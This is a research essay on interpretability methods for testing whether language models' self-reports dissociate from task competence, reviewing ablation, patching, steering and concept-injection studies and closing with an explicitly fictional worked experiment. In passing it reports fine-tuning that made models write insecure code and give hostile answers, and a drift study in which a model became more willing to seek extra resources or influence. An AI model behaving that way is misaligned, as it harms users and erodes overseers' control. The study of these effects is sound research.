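A model's self-reports can reflect worse behavior caused by fine-tuning. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The training examples did not describe the code as insecure, but the model said its code was insecure when the researchers later asked about it.

Fine-tuning made the model worse at writing secure code but better at the behaviour it was trained on, so whether the task was impaired depends on how it is scored. The model may have lost the ability to write secure code, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing insecure code. Researchers could test this by asking it to find the flaw in someone else's program, or by measuring how many examples of good code it takes to restore the original behaviour. If it can still find flaws and recovers after only a few examples,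 the fine-tuning taught a habit and left competence largely intact.

The self-report is also very general. A model can correctly say "my code is insecure" without knowing which of its programs have flaws. Fine-tuning may also have taught it this description separately from the behaviour, as Morris and Plunkett warn. A second 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment*, lends this worry some support. They found that training on insecure code could make models give hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. A model changed this broadly might describe itself unfavourably on many subjects, and be right about its code for that reason.

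The experiment shows that a model can report a learned tendency that its training data never named, but not that it can recognize what it no longer knows.

### Erasing facts at random

To fill the gap, an intervention would have to remove specific knowledge, leave the model fluent and make it impossible to predict from the questions which facts were lost. A researcher could do this with invented facts by making up 1,500 people, choosing 1,000 of them at random and teaching the model where each was born. The researcher would then erase 500 of these birthplaces, also chosen at random, by ablation or by a targeted change to the weights. The erasure must not involve training the model to say "I don't know", because that would teach it the self-report directly.

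Afterwards, the model predicts whether it will name each person's birthplace correctly, and then answers. The people fall into the same groups as the questions in the opening table: facts the model still knows, facts it has lost and facts it never had. An observer who sees only the names cannot do better than chance, because the names were assigned to groups at random. As in concept injection, the difference is inside the model and cannot be seen in the text. The researcher would also test the model with multiple-choice questions, to confirm that the erased facts are gone and not just harder to express.

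The model might still be reacting to the editing rather than to the missing knowledge. To test this, the researcher could use a sham intervention, making equally large but harmless changes to the weights involved in half of the remaining facts. If the model also became doubtful about those facts, it would be reacting to the editing.

The result may depend on where the erasure takes effect. In the case study Lindsey describes, one mechanism seemed to detect whether the model knew a person, and another retrieved facts about them. Erasing only a person's birthplace could leave their name as familiar as before, and the model would then confidently predict that it could state the birthplace when it no longer could. Its predictions would stay accurate only if they depended on whether the fact itself was still available.

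## Testing whether different parts of a model produce answers and self-reports

Testing whether separate mechanisms produce answers and self-reports requires lesions aimed at particular parts of the model. Erasing random facts would show whether a model can tell what it has lost, but not which parts it uses to do so. The targeted parts can be smaller than a layer. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each position separately. A researcher can interfere with a single head, block, direction in the residual stream or position in the text.

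### Ablation, patching and steering as lesions

Ablating a component tests whether the model needs it, while patching tests whether the component's activity is enough by itself. To patch, the researcher runs the model once normally and once on a corrupted input that spoils its answer, then copies one component's activity from the normal run into the corrupted one. If the original answer returns, that activity was sufficient. The two tests can give different results, for example when two heads carry the same information. Ablating either head alone would leave the answer intact, yet patching either one would restore it.

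Steering fits the lesion analogy less well. It can raise or lower every confidence rating without making the ratings less informative, so the researcher also has to measure sensitivity, which is how well the ratings distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Each method needs its own sham.

| Intervention | What can go wrong | Sham or control |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Later layers receive inputs unlike any in training | Ablate random components of the same kind and number; replace activity with an average instead of zero |
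| Patching | Any foreign activity disturbs the run | Patch from another question on which the model had the same confidence |
| Steering | A strong push in any direction degrades the output | Push equally hard in a random direction, or at a position that should not matter |

Researchers should also apply every intervention at several strengths to get the points for a state-trace plot. They should test an unrelated ability too, such as general knowledge, because a model that can barely produce a sentence will do badly at self-report wherever the lesion is.

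### Artificial aphasia

Researchers who try to give language models aphasia, the kind of disorder that Broca and Wernicke described, have run into most of these problems. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models with about 1 billion weights each by setting a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the weights in one component to zero. An automated scorer then checked the output for symptoms of aphasia. Damage to feed-forward components produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of replies, and damage to attention did so in 56.8%. Although these totals were close, feed-forward damage led to more vague and off-topic text, while attention damage did more harm to fluency and word forms.

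Because ablation can push a model outside its normal range, Roll and colleagues treat each result as a stress test rather than a description of what the component normally does. They got similar results when they set the weights to their average value instead of zero, so the results probably don't depend on using zeros.

Larger models were much harder to damage. In a model with 7 billion weights, ablating a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. When the researchers damaged several layers at once, removing a quarter of the weights from one feed-forward component caused repetitive loops in 41% of replies, compared with 2% for one attention component. A score may therefore survive a small ablation because other components carry the same information. Before concluding that a capacity was spared, a researcher should try larger lesions that include the likely backup components.

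*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a damaged model often breaks down in ways no patient does, producing stray brackets or endless repetition. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts from people with and without aphasia and added a category for these failures, "model scrambles". A self-report experiment needs a similar category for replies that contain no usable answer or rating, so that a general breakdown isn't counted as poor self-knowledge. Before scoring a model's attempt to tell the story of Cinderella, the researchers also checked that the model could still say it knew the story. They tested the model after each lesion on questions about global facts and world history as well.

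Their method switched off attention heads until the classifier recognized the desired type of aphasia, then restored the heads that were not needed. It succeeded in 38 of 42 attempts, while the best method guided only by statistics of the patients' transcripts succeeded in 10. This shows how easily a search can find a lesion that produces a pattern chosen in advance. The sets of heads for different types of aphasia overlapped considerably, and the lesions' effects carried over to other tasks less reliably than those of steering. A set of heads whose loss produces Broca-like speech is therefore not a "Broca part" of the model. Likewise, a researcher who searches for heads whose loss impairs only self-report will need to test any set they find on new tasks.

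### Confidence before and after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applied most of these methods to self-report. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and got 77.4% right. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it each question with its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings had an AUROC2 of 0.71.

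The experiment tested whether the model works out its confidence only when asked or already has an estimate by the time it finishes reading the answer. The model can attend only to earlier text, so its activity at the line break after the answer can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If changing that activity changes the rating, the model must have computed something like confidence before reading the request.

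| Intervention | Colon just before the answer | Line break just after it | Next token (sham) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards high or low confidence | No effect | Raised or lowered confidence | No effect |
| Patching after corrupting the answer | No recovery | 24.3% of the lost confidence recovered | No recovery |
| Replacing activity with an average | No effect | Partly disrupted the rating | No effect |

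Steering at the line break worked best in layers 21 to 25 of 62, while steering at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. The model therefore seems to store an estimate at the line break and retrieve it later.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the line break holds information about the answer's content, such as its subject, instead of confidence. They took the activity at the line break from a question the model was unsure about and put it into a question the model was sure about. Stated confidence fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with the same confidence also changed the rating, but less and in no consistent direction, so the line break does carry information about confidence.

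They also blocked attention between particular positions. Preventing the final position from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a sham block did. Preventing it from attending to the line break changed about 21%, but only with a very short prompt. With the full prompt, this block had no effect, probably because the more than one hundred tokens between the two positions passed the information along. Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, also showed redundancy. Patching the line break restored its confidence, but ablating the line break had no effect because the written reasoning carried similar information.

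Stated confidence reflected more than the probabilities that produced the answer. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activity at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this to support a second-order account, in which the model evaluates its answer separately from producing it. However, that activity depends only on the preceding text, so it would be the same if someone else had written the answer. A model could be evaluating how well an answer fits a question without monitoring how it produced the answer.

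To check that steering kept the activations within their natural range, they compared each steered activation with the original by cosine similarity. Only the weaker interventions stayed within the natural variation between questions, although they say all of them did. At the stronger setting, the similarity at the line break was 0.992 or 0.994, below the natural range of 0.998 to 1.000. The same strength pushed the next token just as far out of range without affecting confidence, so being out of range does not by itself explain the result. Even unrelated questions have a similarity of 0.998, so the measure must mostly reflect what all the activations share. Subtracting the average activation first would make the check more sensitive.

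### Why the order of computation matters

These results look like a double dissociation because the colon before the answer produces the answer without affecting stated confidence, and the line break after the answer affects confidence without affecting the answer.

| Where the researcher intervenes | Effect on the answer | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the answer | Expected, but not measured | None |
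| Just after the answer | Impossible | Large |

The result in the lower left cell is guaranteed. A language model writes from left to right, so an intervention at a later position cannot change earlier words. Intervening after the answer would leave it unchanged even if a single mechanism produced both the answer and the confidence rating. The unchanged answer is therefore not evidence that the intervention spared the model's task competence.

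The upper row has a related weakness. Because the researchers pasted the answer into the prompt, intervening at the colon before the answer could not change it either. Their null result shows that the rating depends little on activity left over from the colon. In ordinary use, damage there could change the answer, and a good self-report would have to change too. The study also measured how far ratings moved, not whether they became less accurate, so it does not establish that self-knowledge was impaired in the lower row.

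One remedy is to ask for a second answer after the intervention. The researcher would alter the activity at the line break and then, on separate copies of the trial, ask for either a confidence rating or the model's best answer to the original question. The intervention could now affect the second answer. If that answer stayed as accurate as after a sham intervention while the ratings became less informative, the intervention would have impaired self-report without impairing task performance.

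A model asked to answer again after an intervention might copy its first answer, which is still visible, or revise it because the intervention lowered its confidence, even though its knowledge is intact. Asking the model to forecast whether it will answer correctly avoids both problems. The model reads the question, the researcher intervenes at the question's last token, and the text then continues with either "Answer:" or "Will you answer this correctly?" Both replies come after the intervention and depend on the same altered text, so either could fail. However, a forecast may not use the estimate that the model stores after reading an answer, so the two designs test different kinds of self-report.

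For the other half of the double dissociation, the researcher would damage the position before the answer, let the model answer, and then ask for its confidence without further interference. Self-report would be intact if the model's stated confidence predicted its new mistakes better than an observer reading the same text could.

### Steering a model to abstain

In a companion study, intervening before the answer had a large effect. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to decline. They found a steering direction by comparing trials where the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than declining with trials where the two probabilities were close.

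With steering at the last token of the prompt, the model declined 66.5% of questions at the low-confidence extreme and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. The position before the answer matters here because the next token is the model's decision whether to decline. In the earlier experiment, the model gave its confidence only after a fixed answer.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of this effect to a shift in confidence from the fifth option to the real answers, and about a quarter to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The first figure largely reflects how the program worked. It always chose the most probable option, so moving probability away from the fifth option was bound to reduce how often the model declined. Another part of the study avoids this circularity by measuring GPT-4o's confidence before it could decline. This confidence predicted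 its later abstentions much better than question difficulty did. In all four models analysed, stated confidence also helped to predict abstention after accounting for the option probabilities.

As steering reduced abstention, accuracy on the questions the model did answer fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. This might look like mild damage to the task, but a less cautious model also attempts questions that it would otherwise have skipped. Suppose steering changed only whether the model answered and not which answer it preferred. The share of right answers among the questions it added would be

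(0.930 × 0.537 − 0.335 × 0.592) / (0.930 − 0.335) = 0.51.

The cautious model would then have declined questions it could get right 51% of the time and answered ones it got right 59% of the time, a small difference. If steering also made the model choose worse answers, the declined questions may have been easier than this suggests. The researchers could tell these explanations apart by applying the same steering without the fifth option and scoring an answer to every question.

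### A circuit that inflates confidence

A circuit is a small set of components that together account for a behaviour. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the circuit that makes models state high confidence in wrong answers, using Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion weights each. After a model answered wrongly, the researchers replaced its answer with the right one and asked for its confidence. On many questions, the stated confidence fell sharply. This gave them pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer, which they used to trace the components responsible for the difference in confidence.

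In both models, the components that mattered were mostly in the middle and later layers, and in Qwen they were mostly feed-forward blocks. At least eight of the top ten were usually the same across different sets of questions. Substituting another plausible wrong answer lowered Qwen's confidence almost as much as substituting the right one, and the same ten components mattered most. The circuit therefore seems to respond to whether the model itself gave the answer, rather than whether the answer is true.

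When Zhao and colleagues replaced the activity of ten components in Llama with an average, its calibration error on one set of questions fell from 0.570 to 0.018. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, fell from 0.495 to 0.161. These improvements are large, but a model can improve both scores without any self-knowledge. If a model that is right 20% of the time switches from always stating 75% confidence to always stating 20%, its calibration error falls from 0.55 to 0 and its Brier score from 0.46 to 0.16. Zhao and colleagues do not report AUROC2, which would show whether Llama's confidence became better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

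Zhao and colleagues also compared the confidence circuit in Qwen with the circuit that retrieves the factual answer. The top ten components of each circuit included 17 different components in total, of which three were shared, an overlap of 0.18. They describe the circuits as structurally distinct, but it is hard to say how many shared components to expect by chance. Two random sets of ten from the model's 612 heads and feed-forward blocks would usually share none. If both sets came almost entirely from the 36 feed-forward blocks, they would share two or three by chance.

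Cross-task ablation would be more informative than counting shared components, because two circuits that share no components might still depend on each other, and two that share several might use them differently. The researcher removes the retrieval circuit and measures both answer accuracy and the AUROC2 of the confidence ratings, then does the same with the confidence circuit. The ablation has to be in place both while the model answers and while it rates its confidence. Zhao and colleagues intervened only at the last token before the rating, so their ablation, like the one at the line break, could not have affected the answer.

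Existing evidence gives some reason to expect both scores to fall. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teplica and colleagues, which found that a model's uncertainty, measured from its internal activity, arises largely in the same components that support factual accuracy. A model's stated confidence may also depend on components near the output, so a lesion there could change the stated number without changing the internal estimate. That result would show a dissociation only between recall and the wording of a rating.

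### Noticing an injected concept and naming it

The clearest signs of separate mechanisms so far come from concept injection, in which researchers add a concept's vector to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects anything. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B and tested separately whether the model detected the injection and whether it could name the concept. To test naming alone, they began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected an injected thought, so it only had to name the concept.

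They broke the output of the feed-forward blocks into many smaller features and found a group they call gates, which are active by default and push the model towards answering "No". An injection activates many other features, each sensitive to particular directions, which together suppress the gates. The model can then answer "Yes".

The researchers left the injection in place but reset the gates to their levels without an injection. Detection fell by about three-quarters, from 39.5% to 10.1%, while forced naming fell by only about one-fifth, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Information about the concept was still reaching the output by other routes. Detection also peaked when the injection was in the middle of the network, while naming improved with injections towards the end.

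Resetting the gates switches the push towards "No" back on, so it would be misleading to describe this lesion as "removing" them. The reset will reduce "Yes" replies whatever the model has detected. Forced naming may have suffered less partly because it bypasses the choice between "Yes" and "No". The unaltered model gave no false alarms, so there were none to fall along with the detections, and the result does not show whether the model became less sensitive or only more biased towards "No".

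Lederman and Mahowald's experiments on two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, provide an approximate converse. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they stopped injecting the concept when the prompt ended instead of continuing through the reply. Qwen detected the injection almost as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept far less when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Continued steering seems to have pushed the word into the reply, so the model could name the concept without having identified it when it noticed the injection.

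The model's mistakes support this interpretation. Of 4,733 wrong guesses that named a specific concept, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it. Wrong guesses usually appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones appeared later, up to about 43 words in on average at one layer. Mentioning the concept by name earlier in the conversation also improved naming more than detection.

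Lederman and Mahowald found no false alarms in 30 control trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama. But they also injected a concept into Qwen and asked whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often as it did when asked about itself. The injection seems to have made Qwen more willing to agree with this kind of question at those layers. At other layers, Qwen reported injections in itself clearly more often than in the other model. Even at those layers, at one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

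Together, the two studies come close to showing a double dissociation between noticing and naming. But each half of the evidence comes from a different model, so they cannot establish a double dissociation in either one. A researcher could easily test for one in a single model by applying both interventions to Gemma.

Even a complete result would not separate introspection from competence, because noticing and naming are both self-reports about the same injected state and neither measures performance on a separate task. Naming also may not require self-monitoring, since adding a vector for "bread" makes the model more likely to write "bread". The finding would show that self-report has separate parts, much as the prefrontal patients judged their memories well but not their perceptions.

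To test competence as well, a researcher could adapt Lindsey's sentence-copying experiment by injecting a concept while the model does a sum, then scoring the sum and the report of the injection separately. If self-knowledge is separate from competence, resetting the gates should lower detection and leave arithmetic unchanged. A second lesion, to the components that do arithmetic, should make the sums less accurate and leave detection unchanged. Each intervention would have to be in place before the model gives either reply, to avoid the problem of order.

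### Better access or greater willingness

Training teaches models to refuse harmful requests and often to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues suspected that this training kept Gemma from reporting some injections it could detect. They removed a refusal-related direction from the residual stream and used a weaker injection, because strong ones made the altered model incoherent. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers conclude that models have more introspective capacity than they ordinarily show.

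The model became a more useful detector after the change. With equal numbers of injection and control trials, its replies would have been right 78% of the time, up from 55%. But a model that already had the information could improve in the same way by becoming more willing to say "Yes". The sensitivity score d′, calculated here from the detection and false-alarm rates, is meant to distinguish a gain in information from a greater willingness to say "Yes".

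After the change it is easy to calculate:

d′ = z(0.638) − z(0.073) = 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.81.

Before the change, the false-alarm rate is zero, and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy is to add half a false alarm and one trial, which turns 0 false alarms in n control trials into a rate of 0.5 / (n + 1). The estimate then depends on n. The table applies the same correction to the false-alarm rate after the change. The detection rates don't need it because they are well above zero.

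| Control trials in each condition | d′ before | d′ after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.10 | 1.75 | +0.65 |
| 100 | 1.34 | 1.78 | +0.44 |
| 500 | 1.85 | 1.80 | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 1.80 | −0.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.65 | 1.81 | −0.85 |

With the same percentages, access appears better with 100 control trials, unchanged with 500 and worse with 1,000. Finding no false alarms in a small sample is weak evidence of how rare they are, and d′ is very sensitive to rare events.

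If the original model's false-alarm rate was about 0.12%, or 1 in 860, then its d′ was already 1.81 and access did not change. In that case, removing the refusal direction lowered only the criterion, from 2.14 to 0.55. A model with that false-alarm rate would still produce no false alarms in 500 control trials 56% of the time. Ruling out that rate would take about 2,600 control trials without a false alarm.

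The comparison between Gemma's base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, and the finished model is much more robust. The base model reported an injection on about 42% of control trials and on 40 to 42% of trials with an injection of up to ordinary strength, which gives a d′ of about zero. The finished model detected 38.2% of injections and gave no false alarms. Even with only 50 control trials, its d′ would be about 2. Greater reluctance to say "Yes" could not produce that difference, but the base model may have failed to follow the question.

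Thousands of control trials would make the refusal result easier to interpret and would take little compute. The researchers could also record the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" on every trial and compute the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the model's threshold for answering "Yes". They used these probabilities when they repeated the experiment on several models, but with only 10 control trials at each setting. A model with a false-alarm rate of 7.3% would produce no false alarms in 10 trials 47% of the time.

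That replication included a good sham, which was to remove a random direction by an equal amount. The sham rarely improved detection relative to false alarms, so the effect depends on the refusal direction in particular. But a direction that controlled only the model's willingness to say "Yes" would pass the same test.

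## A complete experiment with worked numbers

The experiment below and its results are fictional. They show how a researcher could plan a test for a double dissociation, analyse the data and decide what to conclude. Any result from a real study appears with the study's name.

### The protocol

The researcher gives a language model with public weights a large set of two-choice questions, such as which of two rivers is longer. The model answers each question without writing out any reasoning, then rates its confidence from 0 to 20. Accuracy measures competence, and the AUROC2 of the ratings measures self-report. Both scores are 0.5 at chance and have a maximum of 1.

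The observer is a second model, trained the same way but from a different random seed. Like the first model, it answers 80% of the questions correctly. It receives each question with the first model's answer and rates that answer on the same scale.

1. **Search.** On 500 questions, the researcher looks for an ablation that lowers AUROC2 and spares accuracy (intervention A) and another that does the reverse (intervention B). These questions play no further part.
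2. **Shams.** For each intervention, the researcher picks an equal number of random components of the same kind to ablate.
3. **Predictions.** Before the main run, the researcher writes down that A will lower AUROC2 by at least 0.10 and B will lower accuracy by at least 0.10. The other score must stay within 0.05 of its original value.
4. **Main run.** The model answers the same 1,000 new questions in every condition. Each intervention is in place both when the model answers and when it rates the answer.

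New questions matter because the effects that stand out in a search tend to be ones that chance has exaggerated. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and looked for changes in seven kinds of behaviour. In a preliminary run, one of the clearest changes was a drop of about 18 percentage points in how often the model declined to seek extra resources or influence. With newly written questions, the drop was 12 points.

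An intervention aimed at a model's self-assessment can also change its task performance. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a 14-billion-parameter model along a direction for its assessment of its own capability raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 25% to 44%.

The written plan should also specify whether the model reasons before it answers. In Kaplan's study, a model whose training data was three-quarters harmful looked unchanged when it reasoned first, with a drop of 1.2 points. With reasoning off, the same model dropped 30 points. A researcher who tested it only with reasoning on would have concluded that the behaviour was spared.

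### Scores and standard errors

| Condition | Accuracy (standard error) | AUROC2 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 (0.013) | 0.80 (0.015) |
| Intervention A | 0.79 (0.013) | 0.58 (0.021) |
| Sham for A | 0.78 (0.013) | 0.78 (0.015) |
| Intervention B | 0.55 (0.016) | 0.79 (0.014) |
| Sham for B | 0.78 (0.013) | 0.78 (0.015) |

The standard error of an accuracy p over n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an AUROC2 of a, with R right answers and W wrong ones, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives

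SE² = [a(1 − a) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − a²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − a²)] / (RW),

where Q₁ = a/(2 − a) and Q₂ = 2a²/(1 + a). The formula needs only the area and the two counts. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with a method that uses the whole curve, on forty sets of results from drug-docking software, and found close agreement. The two largest disagreements came from sets with only eight and sixteen positive cases, where the whole-curve method is itself likely to be imprecise and the formula may be the better guide.

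The simplest standard error for a difference between two conditions is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which assumes that the conditions use different questions. Here they use the same questions, and a question that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in another, so this formula usually gives too large a value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) subtracts 2r × SE₁ × SE₂ under the square root, where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. With r = 0.5, the standard error of the accuracy difference between A and no change falls from 0.018 to 0.013. The calculations below use the larger figure.

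AUROC2 needs more care because an intervention changes which answers are right. The researcher can resample whole questions, keeping each question's results from every condition together, and recalculate the difference in AUROC2 each time. Software may need a non-default setting for this. For example, *pROC*, a package for comparing ROC curves, by default keeps the numbers of right and wrong answers fixed when it resamples, but here those numbers are outcomes of the experiment and should vary.

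### Testing the impaired and spared scores

The researcher compares each impaired score with the score from its sham, to remove the effect of disturbing the model in general. She compares each spared score with the unchanged model's score, because a sham that did some harm would lower the baseline and make the test for sparing too easy to pass.

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Interval |
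|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC2, A minus sham | −0.20 | 0.026 | −0.25 to −0.15 (95%) |
| Accuracy, B minus sham | −0.23 | 0.020 | −0.27 to −0.19 (95%) |
| Accuracy, A minus no change | −0.01 | 0.018 | −0.040 to 0.020 (90%) |
| AUROC2, B minus no change | −0.01 | 0.020 | −0.044 to 0.024 (90%) |

Both impairments are clearly larger than 0.10. The other two differences are not significant, but that alone does not show that the scores were spared. Suppose the researcher had used only 100 questions and accuracy had fallen from 0.80 to 0.70. The standard error would be 0.061 and the p-value 0.10, so even a ten-point loss would not be significant. Inferring no difference from a non-significant result is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026).

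An equivalence test assumes that the score has changed by a meaningful amount unless the data rule that out. Lakens (2017) explains the usual version, two one-sided tests, in *Equivalence Tests*. One checks whether the data rule out a fall of 0.05 or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a rise of that size. If both are significant at the 5% level, the score is equivalent to the original for practical purposes. This happens exactly when the 90% interval for the change lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05, as both intervals do here.

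The margin of 0.05 is a judgement about how much loss would matter. It is a sixth of the unchanged model's lead over chance on either score. Servajean and Servajean used the same margin for AUROC2. They called a difference negligible if its interval lay inside the margin, practically significant if it lay outside, and inconclusive if it overlapped the edge. The change in the shams' AUROC2 is inconclusive by that rule, because its 90% interval runs from −0.055 to 0.015, so random damage of this size may do slight harm.

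The researcher was also lucky that both equivalence tests passed. With 1,000 questions, both would pass only about 44% of the time even if the interventions had no effect on the spared scores, treating the tests as independent. With 2,000 questions, both would pass about 91% of the time. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests, but for a different purpose, detecting a three-point difference between two models.

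The claim requires all four tests to succeed, so it needs no correction for multiple tests. A researcher who tried four kinds of self-report and needed only one to work would need a correction. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends naming a small set of main tests in advance, correcting across them if there are several, and labelling all other tests exploratory.

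### The interaction and the state-trace plot

An interaction test asks whether switching from B to A changes the two scores differently:

(0.79 − 0.55) − (0.58 − 0.79) = 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45.

The interaction's standard error is about 0.033, so the interaction is far from zero. But an interaction can arise without any crossing. The same calculation gives 0.68 in the earlier example, where two ablations depleted a single resource to 70% and 30%. The important result here is that the two differences have opposite signs. Accuracy is 0.24 higher under A than under B (95% interval 0.20 to 0.28), while AUROC2 is 0.21 higher under B (0.16 to 0.26).

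On the state-trace plot, U is the unchanged model and S marks both shams.

```
AUROC2
0.80 |     B                      S U
0.70 |
0.60 |                             A
     +--------------------------------
      0.50      0.60      0.70      0.80
                                Accuracy
```

No single process that helps both scores could produce the results for A and B. A single process that helps the task and harms self-report still could, because a line from B through U to A never rises by more than the noise. The shams are too close to U to rule out such a process. The researcher therefore makes the sham much stronger, until both scores fall to about 0.65. This new point completes a reversed association, which no single process can produce.

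### The observer gap

The observer has to be as skilled as the model in every condition, and B makes this difficult. An unaltered observer, which gets 200 of the 1,000 questions wrong, could detect most of the damaged model's errors by working out the answers itself. Even if all 200 of its errors were among the damaged model's 450, the observer would approve all 550 right answers and reject 250 of the wrong ones, for an AUROC2 of (1 + 1 − 200/450)/2 = 0.78. The model's own AUROC2 of 0.79 would be barely higher.

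For condition B, the researcher therefore repeats the search for B in the observer and damages the observer until it also answers 55% correctly. The researcher leaves the observer unaltered in the other conditions.

| Condition | Model's AUROC2 | Observer's AUROC2 | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Intervention A | 0.58 | 0.70 | −0.12 | −0.18 to −0.06 |
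| Either sham | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| Intervention B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 |

The unchanged model has an advantage in judging its own answers. A removes that advantage, while B leaves most of it. The observer's score stays steady under A, so A did not make the answers harder to judge.

The researcher should also ask the model to rate the observer's answers while A is in place. If those ratings worsen as much as the model's ratings of its own answers, A has damaged the model's ability to judge any answer or to use the rating scale, rather than self-monitoring in particular.

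### Answers that the model could correct

Condition B has a further complication. A model that always picks the option it thinks more likely cannot have an AUROC2 of 0.79 at 55% accuracy. Its best possible score comes from being certain of 100 answers and guessing the other 900, half of them correctly. Then 100 of its 550 right answers outrank every wrong one and the other 450 tie with them:

100/550 + ½ × 450/550 = 0.59.

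The general limit at accuracy p is (3p − 1)/(2p). The unchanged model scores 0.80, below its limit of 0.875. Under B, the ratings must contain information about the right option that the model did not use when it answered. If the ratings follow normal distributions, reversing every answer that the model rates as more likely wrong than right would raise its accuracy from 55% to about 72%.

B has therefore disrupted how the model chooses an answer more than it has removed knowledge. This would still be notable, because the rating would use information that no longer affected the answer, but it would not show that a model can recognize which facts it has lost. Testing that claim requires either open-ended questions, which have no such limit, or a milder intervention that keeps accuracy above about 70%, because an AUROC2 of 0.79 is compatible with ordinary choosing only above that level.

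### A second score and a second wording

The researcher repeats the analysis with the M-ratio, which corrects for task performance. It falls from 1.19 in the unchanged model to 0.30 under A, which confirms the impairment. The ratio of 7.6 under B is not reliable evidence of better self-knowledge, because B has cut the sensitivity of the answers to 0.25, which is close to chance.

The information score suits B better. If the ratings follow bell curves and the researcher reduces them to "sure" and "unsure", the score is 0.135 with no change, 0.008 under A and 0.138 under B, which is the same pattern as before.

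A second wording asks the model to choose a phrase, from "almost certainly wrong" to "almost certainly right", instead of a number. AUROC2 is then 0.79 with no change, 0.60 under A and 0.78 under B, and the result under B again passes the equivalence test. If A had impaired only the numerical ratings, it would have damaged the model's use of numbers rather than its self-knowledge. *Measured or Real?* (2026) treats different wordings and orders of the answer options as repeated measurements of the same items. The same treatment is appropriate here, so the second wording does not increase the number of questions in the sample.

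### Crawford and Garthwaite's criteria

Neuropsychologists often compare one patient with a small group of healthy controls. Under the conventional rule, a patient who is impaired on one task and normal on another shows a dissociation. Crawford and Garthwaite, in *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, used simulations to study how often such methods give false results. Their criteria for a classical dissociation also require the difference between the two tasks to be unusual among healthy people. A strong dissociation has deficits on both tasks and an unusual difference between them.

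To test for a deficit, they compare the patient's score x with the mean m and standard deviation s of n controls:

t = (x − m) / (s√((n + 1)/n)).

The square root allows for the uncertainty of a small control group. Suppose 20 controls average 50 on each of two tasks, with a standard deviation of 10. A patient who scores 30 on one and 34 on the other has t-values of −1.95 and −1.56. The one-sided cut-off is −1.73, so the patient is "impaired" on the first task and "normal" on the second, which counts as a dissociation under the conventional rule. But if the tasks have a correlation of 0.5, about 69% of healthy people differ between them by at least four points, so the patient's four-point gap would not be significant in the test of the difference. In simulations, the conventional rule very often produced false dissociations for patients whose two deficits were equal.

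*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that only the difference between tasks is logically necessary, and that dropping the other requirements makes real dissociations easier to detect. That is reasonable when researchers can't test a patient for another month to collect more data. But they can ask a language model another 10,000 questions, so they have little reason to give up the stricter criteria.

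Because a model can be copied, the unchanged copy provides the score before the injury, which neuropsychologists usually have to estimate from other people. A model can also be tested without limit, which makes "no significant deficit" a poor definition of sparing. With a million questions per condition, a fall in accuracy from 0.800 to 0.798 would be highly significant and would count as a deficit. An equivalence margin avoids this problem because more testing narrows the confidence interval without changing how large a loss matters.

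Random ablations take over the role of the control group. Under A, AUROC2 fell by 0.22 and accuracy by 0.01, so self-report fell by 0.21 more than the task did. Suppose that across 200 random ablations of the same size, this difference averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Then

t = (0.21 − 0.01) / (0.04 × √(201/200)) = 5.0.

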